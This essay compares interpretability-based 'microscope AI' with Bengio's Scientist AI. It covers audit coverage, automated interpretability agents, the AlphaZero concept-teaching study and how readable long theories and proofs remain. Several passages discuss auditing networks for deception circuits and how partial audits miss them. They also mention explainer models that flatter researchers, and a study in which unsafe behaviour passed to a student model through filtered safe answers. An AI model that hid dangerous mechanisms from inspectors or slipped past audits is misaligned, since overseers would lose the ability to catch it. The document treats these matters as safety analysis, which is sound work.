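Suppose a network contains ten facts about planets that no astronomer knows, and an astronomer can read a random 30% of the network with her tools. She has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding at least one of the facts, which would be enough for a discovery.

Now suppose an inspector uses the same tools on a Predictor that contains ten dangerous mechanisms. The chance of catching all ten is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. If there is only one mechanism, the inspector still misses it 70% of the time. And if one Predictor in ten contained such a mechanism, finding nothing would lower the probability only from 10% to about 7%:

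0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.072

In a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues use the same 30% in a hypothetical audit that finds no mechanism for deception. They recommend that auditors state how much they examined. An audit can support the claim that auditors found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of connections, but not the claim that none exists.

The calculation is too optimistic for both uses, because real tools don't read a random sample. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov's group tested mostly recovered common features, while new facts and hidden goals may both be rare. Mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. If the astronomer misreads a feature, her law will probably fail on the next comet, but if an inspector wrongly clears a Predictor, people may find out only after it has done harm.

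Partial success in interpretability helps a Scientist AI when the inspector finds a dangerous mechanism, since one is enough to reject a Predictor. Some useful checks don't require understanding the network's concepts. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues suggested comparing networks with similar training error to see whether numbers available to the training program, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, training may be favouring dangerous networks by accident.

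### Olah's curve

Whether full success is realistic depends on how readability changes as networks become more capable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve Olah drew of this relationship. On this curve, simple models such as linear regression are clear because anyone can read off their coefficients. Larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the full concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger networks can represent crisp concepts, so they become easier to read again, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people. His evidence for the improvement came from image networks, where he found InceptionV1 easier to read than the weaker AlexNet.

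Neural networks seem to become hard to interpret while they are still small. Barez and colleagues describe work on small networks trained on group operations, which combine two elements by a fixed rule, as when one rotation of a square followed by another gives a third. One team explained the networks' method in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. All three teams had access to every weight and understood the task perfectly.

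Networks of middling capability are hard to interpret, but Olah may have been wrong about why. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that when the company's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found that the vast majority of neurons mixed unrelated concepts. If superposition is the reason, the concepts may already be clear, and a more capable network won't necessarily separate them.

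Results from larger models give some support to the next stretch, where concepts become crisp again. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features for subtle ideas, such as one Amodei mentions for "genres of music that express discontent". But he also says that Anthropic found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts, and larger models are more complicated.

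Olah's curve describes how clear each concept is, which matters most to someone looking for a discovery. An auditor also needs to know what share of the network people can describe, and that share could fall even as concepts become clearer. The evidence comes from different networks and tools, so it can't establish the shape of the curve for either clarity or the share described.

There is little evidence about alien concepts. Grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, which suggests that experts can learn some concepts that are new to them, at least in a game with fixed rules. A network can also be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so parts of it might be alien while the rest is easy to read. Hubinger, who wrote the account of Olah's views, thought the final drop in interpretability might disappear if AI helped the person reading the network.

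### From complete understanding to practical goals

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He bet that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the tools could come three to nine years too late. He hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that would close only some of the gap.

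Anthropic set a goal of having tools that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As early evidence, Amodei cites an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise is a larger version of Olah's auditing game, and it is closer to what a Scientist AI needs than to what microscope AI needs.

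Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less ambitious in 2025. In March, it said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority after finding that simple linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In December, it announced a broader turn to pragmatic goals. Researchers would pick a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first and measure their progress on it.

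Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six directions in the field and contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a whole model. They rate the pragmatic approach as easy to scale and useful soon. The ambitious approach is slow and hard to scale, but they consider it more robust against a model that deceives the people inspecting it.

The pragmatic turn in interpretability helps Scientist AI more than microscope AI. A probe that recognizes harmful intent could help monitor Scientist AI's Predictor, but microscope AI needs tools, such as sparse autoencoders, that can find concepts nobody was looking for. Interpretability research could therefore succeed by its new, pragmatic standard while microscope AI makes little progress.

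According to the review, researchers can extract interpretable features, find circuits for particular tasks and change a model's behaviour in targeted ways, but many behaviours remain unexplained and the methods often fail on unfamiliar inputs. The computing required is another obstacle, since training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours. Many newer models also split layers into "experts", sometimes 256 or more per layer, and send each input through only a few of them. Patching one layer can then change which experts the later layers use, which makes the patch's effect harder to interpret.

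According to Barez and colleagues, the belief that understanding a model makes it safer is also largely untested. Their review describes a field still well short of Anthropic's goal for 2027. Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI, is one of the review's five senior advisers, so he has not turned away from interpretability, even though his design is meant to work without it.

### AI systems that do the research

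People can't label a billion features by hand, so researchers increasingly use AI to label them. In the standard method, one language model describes a feature, and a second uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. The description scores well if the predictions match the feature's actual activity.

Newer systems run whole studies. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe one they released in August. A person sets the topic, then a group of AI agents proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the results and revises whatever fails. The agents can draw on 13,000 earlier studies and a library of 32 methods.

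To test the system, the researchers gave it only the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers and had it design and run its own experiments to check that claim. Three human experts scored the work on four criteria, with averages between 83% and 92%, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The scores measure how sound the work was, such as whether it used proper controls, not the share of findings the system confirmed. On papers about safety, it scored only 67%.

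In one of its own studies, Mechanist examined how language models handle beliefs. If a prompt says that James wrongly believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model should be able to say both where the final is and where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about what someone believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off a different group of heads cut factual accuracy from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on beliefs rose to 100%.

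This is knowledge about a network, so it adds nothing to the knowledge that microscope AI is meant to extract. It is more promising for a Scientist AI, whose whole design depends on distinguishing "X" from "someone said X". Inspectors could look for a similar division inside a Predictor, but finding one wouldn't prove that the part handling facts tracks the truth, since that part might track what most people believe.

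Another study came closer to microscope AI. Mechanist searched the labelled features of Evo 2, the DNA network, for one linked to alpha helices, then made that feature more active while the network wrote new DNA. Across 900 sequences, the average share of helix in the encoded proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%. Strengthening a random feature had no such effect (43.2%). Strengthening the helix feature too much damaged the sequences, and far fewer contained a stretch that could encode a protein.

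The agents needed only one feature from the network, so this example shows how partial understanding can be useful. The result is not a discovery, because biologists have known about alpha helices for decades. The helix figures also come from another network's predictions of protein structure, not laboratory measurements.

Automation could help both proposals, but Barez and colleagues warn that a flaw in the explaining model can affect every explanation it produces. Such models may also report mainly positive results or favor explanations likely to please the researcher. The review suggests that experts check a random sample, for example 5% of the explanations. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million explanations, or about twelve years of full-time work at one minute each. The review also cites evidence that current tools for reading internals give automated agents no clear advantage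 over questioning the model being studied and analyzing its answers. Wang and colleagues recommend that people keep setting the goals and the standards of evidence, even though Mechanist can run without them.

### What a Scientist AI needs instead

The Scientist AI column of the table applies only if someone manages to build a Scientist AI. Doing so requires solving research problems that would remain even if interpretability succeeded.

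Even rare errors add up when a program rewrites sources at scale. If it processed 10 billion records and filed one false claim as fact for every million, the Predictor would treat 10,000 false statements as certain. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could attack the rewriting program.

At that scale, language models would presumably have to do much of the rewriting, and checking the content of their output may not be enough. In another of Mechanist's studies, the agents trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice and kept only its safe answers. A second model trained on those answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for one trained on a normal model's answers. Wang and colleagues started the teacher and the student from the same base model. The Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, so it may be protected from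 this effect, but nobody has tested that with rewritten sources.

Inference over a very large space of theories is a separate problem. The exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, so Bengio and colleagues propose leaving a margin for error. For example, if an answer may be released only when the probability of harm is below 1%, and the Predictor's answers are within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior, the program should require an estimate below 0.6%. This works only if someone knows the size of the error, including any error from theories the search has missed. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

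A Scientist AI also has to use words as people do. The argument that the data will lead it to do so is informal, and it is weakest for new scientific concepts. The most direct way to check such a concept would be to find out what the Predictor's internal representation of it responds to, which would require the same interpretability tools as microscope AI.

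## How human understanding limits both approaches

Even if the astronomer's tools worked perfectly and showed her every feature in the network, she would still have to understand those features before anyone could use them. With a Scientist AI, she could use an answer without understanding it, and try to understand it later if she wanted to.

### Where someone has to understand

Microscope AI requires human understanding at three steps. The astronomer first has to label a feature, for example as "the sun's pull". She then has to turn the label into a claim about planets, such as the inverse-square law. Finally, she has to work out what the law implies for her goal, such as steering a spacecraft. If she fails at any step, she can't use what the network has learned.

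A probability from a Scientist AI can go straight into a decision. Suppose a comet fragment might hit a town, and evacuating the town would cost 1 million dollars but prevent 200 million dollars of harm if the fragment hit. Evacuation is worth the cost whenever:

probability of a hit × 200 million > 1 million

This means any probability above 0.5%. The mayor needs only the number and a good reason to trust it, just as people can rely on a computer-checked proof that few of them understand. Ordinary code could compare the number with that threshold without anyone reading it.

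People need to understand an answer when they want to learn from it or check it. They can check some forecasts by counting how often the predicted events happen, but for a forecast about the year 2100 they would have to judge the reasons. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to question those reasons level by level. If each statement rests on three others, five levels contain 363 statements (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243), which would take about six hours to read at one minute each.

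### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The fullest test of whether people can learn new concepts from a network comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. Most interpretability research looks in the overlap, because researchers search for concepts they already know. Schut's team looked for concepts in M − H, the machine knowledge that people lack.

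With enough effort, people might be able to learn some of the concepts that neural networks use and humans lack, but perhaps not all of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls machine concepts "alien" if nobody can effectively translate them into human ones. It also states the conjecture on which interpretability depends, that few or no alien concepts are vital to how a network behaves.

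AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one sequence to another because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in the network's activations. They compared activations along the chosen sequence, z⁺, with those along rejected ones, z⁻, and looked for a concept vector v:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

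The sum is called the L1 norm, and minimizing it favors vectors with few nonzero entries. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require a minimum gap, such as 1. Suppose the chosen sequence's activations exceed those of one rejected sequence by (2, 1, 0) and those of another by (2, 0, 1). The vectors (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both give a gap of 1 in each case, but their norms are 0.5 and 2, so the method picks the first.

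To find advanced concepts, the team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale for chess players, a large gap at AlphaZero's level. The team then applied two filters, the first of which was teachability. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. In the examples the team reports, this training improved the earlier version much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

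The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters. Because the filter compares games, it may keep ideas that human players know but that rarely show up in their games.

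Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages without names, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the total number of puzzles.

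| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, although the fourth player gained only one. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. No control group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the second set may have been easier. The players might also have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero tested for this by using random positions, but the experiment with people didn't.

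The *PNAS* version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls its human study preliminary and a proof of concept. That seems right, because the study makes it plausible that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas but can't show how much they learned or whether they would win more games.

The players' comments show more clearly what was new. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. Provoking a pawn is a familiar idea, but here the moved pawn made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever, and solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Another player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about space before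 the lesson but missed it in another such puzzle afterward.

The study used the vectors only to select puzzles, and the players learned from AlphaZero's moves, so nobody had to name the concepts or state them as rules. The study therefore avoided the first two points at which microscope AI requires human understanding. Avoiding them is harder in science, where a network's output can't be treated as the correct answer. A biologist who learned from examples to recognize a pattern in cells would still need experiments to find out what it meant.

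Another chess study suggests that networks move away from human concepts as they process a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes on a network that plays at grandmaster level. The probes recognized concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% in layer 15 of 18. They describe the later layers as alien. However, these layers may have dropped information that the network no longer needed to choose a move, so the lower accuracy isn't evidence that they contain new concepts.

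### The cost of labelling

Schut's team had to teach only a few concepts. Labelling everything in a large network would be a much bigger job. Suppose a dictionary contains 10 million features and a person needs one minute for each:

10,000,000 minutes / 60 ≈ 167,000 hours

Spending one minute on each of 10 million features would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years at 2,000 hours a year. A large company could afford a team of 83 people to finish in one year. But one minute is enough only for familiar concepts. If filters as strict as those in the chess study reduced the 10 million features to 175,000, and each of these took an hour to understand, the work would take 175,000 hours, slightly longer than spending a minute on every feature.

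The astronomer may not need most of the labels. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues against explaining AI through its smallest parts, noting that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. The same point gives someone looking for one law a reason to ignore most features and search for larger patterns.

Automated labelling removes most of the human work, but people then have to trust the model that writes the labels. Suppose 90% of the labels are right and a million are wrong. The astronomer could check 1,000 random labels in 17 hours and estimate the accuracy to within about two percentage points, but she still wouldn't know which of the other labels were wrong. If one feature in 10,000 represented something new to science, her sample would probably include no such features. The model might also mislabel these features more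 often than others, because it would tend to describe a new concept as the nearest familiar one.

The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is sceptical of such labelling. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), he observes that researchers had already labelled neurons in image networks automatically, but that this had not changed how people made those networks safer. A commenter on the essay worried that people would need one AI to interpret the network, another to interpret that AI, and so on. People can break this chain by checking labels at random, but only for labels they can judge.

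The model could also teach people its concepts. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose conversations in which a language model estimates what the user understands and adapts its explanations. This might help people learn concepts they wouldn't have thought to look for. But it gives a less complete picture of the network than direct inspection can, and it relies on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues therefore consider it less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model may be deceptive.

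### Competition with agents

While people are still working out what a network knows, a competitor could let an agent act. Olah largely agrees with the writer Gwern, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat systems that only inform people. One of Gwern's arguments is about speed and uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when one step stays slow:

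maximum speed-up = 1 / share of the original time taken by the slow step

If human understanding takes up a tenth of the time in a research project, AI can make the project at most ten times faster. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the people at first contributed a great deal. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, even slips of the mouse.

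Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can do whatever a purely informative system can.

Segerie applies both arguments to microscope AI and adds that people learn from programs mainly by watching what they do, as Go players do when they study a program's moves rather than its weights. He also doubts that microscope AI would find much. People can already look up facts that are written down, and a system that has to run experiments to find new ones must be an agent. That leaves patterns hidden in existing data, and he thinks a system that could find deep truths this way would probably be too capable to be safe.

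The Alzheimer's study is a partial counterexample. Goodfire found a hidden pattern in existing data, fragment length, by studying a network with no dangerous abilities, though the finding still needs larger tests. People can also run experiments themselves, as the astronomer does when she tests her law on a comet. The chess study supports both sides. It used AlphaZero's internals to choose what to teach, but the players learned from AlphaZero's moves, and AlphaZero had learned by playing rather than from a fixed dataset.

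In the discussion under Segerie's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the uses of a breakthrough are hard to imagine in advance, as they were for electricity. Segerie replied that this argument would justify any line of research. He later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, though he still saw big problems with them.

Gwern's argument about speed is strongest where a person has to approve every decision. With microscope AI, someone has to understand each discovery only once. After Goodfire had written its formula for fragment length, a computer could apply it to a million blood samples without waiting for anyone. A Scientist AI depends even less on human speed, because code can use its probabilities immediately.

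Neither system carries out tasks for customers, however. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Olah's hope for microscopes therefore depends on unusual conditions. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the largest group of AI developers could perhaps rely on microscopes for quite some time if it had a strong lead and very good interpretability tools, which might give it time to learn how to make agents safe.

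### The feeling of understanding

People can also believe they understand something when they don't. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a classic experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, participants gave lower ratings. This illusion of explanatory depth was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures.

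*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools encourage this illusion and two others. In one, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their tools. In the other, they believe a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its makers' choices.

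The astronomer might mistake the orbit network's accurate forecasts for an explanation, an error that Messeri and Crockett call the prediction–explanation fallacy. With a sparse autoencoder, she might forget that it finds only directions in the network's activations. With a Scientist AI, she might take its probabilities as neutral, although they depend on the language in which it writes theories. A readable explanation could also make her feel she understands a mechanism that she couldn't explain herself.

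Messeri and Crockett warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They base this forecast mostly on earlier psychological research, not on measurements of AI's effect on science. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies to the broader charge that scientists suffer from such illusions. He argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists who treat them as provisional know this. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods before a study. For the astronomer, preregistration would mean writing down the comet's expected path before looking at the new observations.

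Experiments on AI explanations confirm that people can feel informed without being informed. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explain AI predictions, with and without explanations by a language model. The model's explanations raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points, but those ratings measure only how people felt. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions poorly.

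*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants found a model's reasoning traces least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, and 56.5% of responses rated them as helpful. They found supportive explanations that a model produced separately, after the answer, most helpful. People became worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. A Scientist AI could cause the same problem if people judged its explanations by how helpful they seemed.

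Explanations can still improve people's work. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. They had the AI's help while they worked, so the result doesn't show that they would do better on their own afterward.

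Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested learning more directly, with 628 people, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. These contrastive explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. For example, if such a system predicted that the astronomer would expect a comet to return because its path curves round the sun, it would explain that the comet is moving too fast for the sun to hold it.

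It may also help to give people an explanation and let them reach the conclusion themselves. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier evidence that this improves learning without reducing accuracy, though researchers had tested it only when the AI was right. A Scientist AI could do something similar by showing its latent statements before its final probability.

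Scientist AI could also estimate what a reader is likely to get wrong, as it would anything else. But LawZero couldn't train it to choose the explanations that teach readers the most, because the rule against rewarding it for the effects of its answers applies to good effects too.

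## Whether explicit theories stay readable as they grow

If LawZero can't reward a Scientist AI for teaching well, it needs another way to keep the AI's theories readable. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say a core safety requirement is that people understand why the system makes its statements. They expect the scoring of theories to meet much of this requirement, because it favors short theories that predict well and need little computing power. Human scientists look for the same qualities, so the theories should resemble human science, with a few causes for each effect and a rule in words or mathematics connecting them.

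### Why short theories might resemble human science

The history of science gives this argument some support. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, students can learn it, and it predicts orbits very well. But scientists could only propose theories that people can understand, and Bengio and colleagues describe human theories as interpretable "by construction". The record therefore shows that some good theories are readable, but not how many are too long or too strange for people to have found.

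The length penalty counts bits, which are a poor measure of a reader's effort. Suppose a theory of comets mentions one combination of speed, distance and brightness 500 times. Writing out the combination takes 300 bits, while a name for it takes 20:

written out each time: 500 × 300 = 150,000 bits

defined once, then named: 300 + 20 + 500 × 20 = 10,320 bits

The second version is almost 140,000 bits shorter, so its prior probability is vastly higher, even if the combination means nothing to any astronomer. New terms can also build on each other. If the first combines two familiar terms, and each later one uses the term before it twice, the twentieth stands for about a million familiar terms (2²⁰). All 20 definitions would fit on a page, but nobody could understand the last one by writing it out in familiar terms.

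In a sparse theory, each effect has only a few direct causes, so each mechanism is easy to follow. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favor many such small mechanisms. A theory of a living cell might contain a million of them, so reading it could take years, as labelling a large dictionary of features would. Tracing a distant influence is harder still, because if every effect has three direct causes, each effect has 59,049 (3¹⁰) chains of causes ten steps long.

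A Scientist AI with limited computing power would use chemistry for large molecules instead of quantum physics because it favors theories that need less computation. Human chemists have a similar limit, so in this case the AI's theories would resemble human science. But the machine's own limit determines which theory it uses. With far more computing power, it could apply the equations of physics directly to larger molecules. The theory would then be shorter and easier to state, but a chemist could no longer work out by hand why it implies a particular forecast.

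A theory can also be only partly readable. Besides the last-resort "theory" made of a network's settings, the 2025 paper allows a mechanism to contain a complex numerical formula. An astronomer might therefore get a clear diagram of ten causes in which one arrow stands for a formula with a thousand fitted constants.

### How long a theory can get

The length penalty sets no maximum. A longer theory wins if it fits the data enough better, and the more data there are, the more length a small improvement can justify. For a passage that makes every record 1% more probable, the break-even length is:

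extra bits = number of records × log₂(1.01)

With 10 billion records, the passage may be 144 million bits long. The table converts such lengths into words of plain text, at about 50 bits per word, and into reading time, at 240 words a minute.

| Length of theory | As plain text | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits | 20,000 words | 1.4 hours |
| 144 million bits | 2.9 million words | 200 hours |
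| 1 billion bits | 20 million words | 1,400 hours |
| 160 billion bits | 3.2 billion words | 220,000 hours |

The last row gives the size of a last-resort theory made of 10 billion 16-bit weights. Reading it would take 110 working years and teach the reader nothing, because the weights aren't words. The reading times in the other rows are probably too low. An efficient language for theories would be denser than plain text, so a million bits might expand to 80,000 words of English. People also read science more slowly than novels. At 1,000 words an hour, the 20 million words in the third row would take ten working years.

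A reader might also have to deal with many theories at once, because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, several may perform about equally well. Suppose 20 yes-or-no questions about comets are open and the answers don't depend on each other. Each combination of answers is a separate theory, so there are about a million. If all are equally probable, reading any one of them explains almost nothing about a forecast that averages over the whole set. But these theories differ only in the 20 answers, so the reader could read the shared part once, followed by the 20 questions with a probability for each. This shortcut doesn't work for theories that share few concepts, such as one built on circles whose centers move along other circles and one built on gravity.

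Microscope AI has the same difficulty with length. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah guesses that the code recovered from a network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core program of a widely used operating system. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a recent mathematical proof of 43.1 million lines is longer than the kernel. At five seconds a line, reading the kernel would take less than 60,000 hours, or 30 working years.

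Programmers can work on the kernel anyway because they have divided it into parts with agreed interfaces. Someone fixing the keyboard code can ignore most of the rest. So Olah is right that people can understand a text of this size without any one person reading all of it. But programmers chose the kernel's divisions and names to help each other. With code recovered from a network, training would determine how it was divided, and readers would have to supply the names.

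### Mathematical proofs as evidence

Mathematics is a good test of whether explicit accounts stay readable, because a proof can include every step and a computer can check each one. Any difficulty in reading such a proof comes from its length and unfamiliar ideas. AI systems have also begun to produce proofs faster than people can study them.

The proof that Huxiu compared with the kernel is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The result is short: every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October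 2026, Axiom announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, besides many misprints and other small errors. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 proof was false, and that the agents repaired the argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. Any specialist could have checked the faulty proof for 40 years, so writing an argument down does not guarantee that someone will check it.

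The computer-checked versions of three large bodies of mathematics are far longer than the versions people read. Anthropic published one for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes another, for a reference work on algebraic geometry.

| Work | Pages written for people | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | 15,000 | 43.1 million | 2,900 |
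| Stacks Project | 7,500 | 16 million | 2,100 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13 million | 100,000 |

The difference is partly because Lean needs every small step, including those a mathematician would skip. Fermat's Last Theorem stands out because the 129 pages by Andrew Wiles rely on a large body of earlier work that his readers already knew or could look up, while the Lean version had to build much of it from the beginning. A proof can be short for people because they share so much knowledge with its author. A Scientist AI's theory would lose that advantage wherever its concepts were new, and a biologist reading it would have to learn the missing background first.

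A different result from October 2026 gives more reason for optimism. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a long list of conditions holds, each involving three variables. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method whose running time, leaving out constants and less important factors, is:

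2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴.

Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler refutation. The first proof an AI finds is therefore not always the most readable, and experts can sometimes find a better one quickly.

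O'Donnell and Kintali kept their method simple partly by not seeking the best possible running time. That is harmless here, because a slower method still refutes the hypothesis. Simplifying a Scientist AI's theory would be riskier. If the astronomer reads a simplified theory while the system forecasts with the full one, she may not see why the two give different predictions for an unusual comet.

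This was also a famous problem, so experts dropped other work to study the solution. OpenAI had released 712 papers on October 6, and an expert who needed a week for each would take nearly 14 years. A Scientist AI would produce explanations much faster than that, and most would be on questions that no leading expert has time for.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

A person may check every line of a proof and still not understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he worked through a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he was satisfied with each step. His adviser, Michael Sipser, then asked him for the intuition behind it, and he had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. Fortnow also points out that people wrote unclear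 proofs long before AI did, and that he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones.

Many mathematicians care more about intuition than about checked results. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The medalists say that mathematicians traditionally spent years presenting, discussing and simplifying a new proof until students could learn it from a textbook. They fear that results will now arrive too fast for anyone to do this work.

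Not every mathematician ranks the two goals this way. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but describes a spectrum. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others want above all to understand and value solving problems as a means to that. He doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. Possible users of a Scientist AI vary in the same way. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town needs a reliable probability, while the astronomer wants to know how comets work.

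Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that the classification was already too much for any one person to absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. In his view, experts choose what to understand and can safely build on the rest once a computer has checked it.

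Nguyen's argument is strong for mathematics, where Lean can verify the parts nobody reads. For a theory about comets or cells, a computer can check that a forecast follows from the theory, but only observations can show whether the theory is true, and they may not test the part that matters. An error in an unread passage could therefore go unnoticed as long as the theory predicted familiar cases well.

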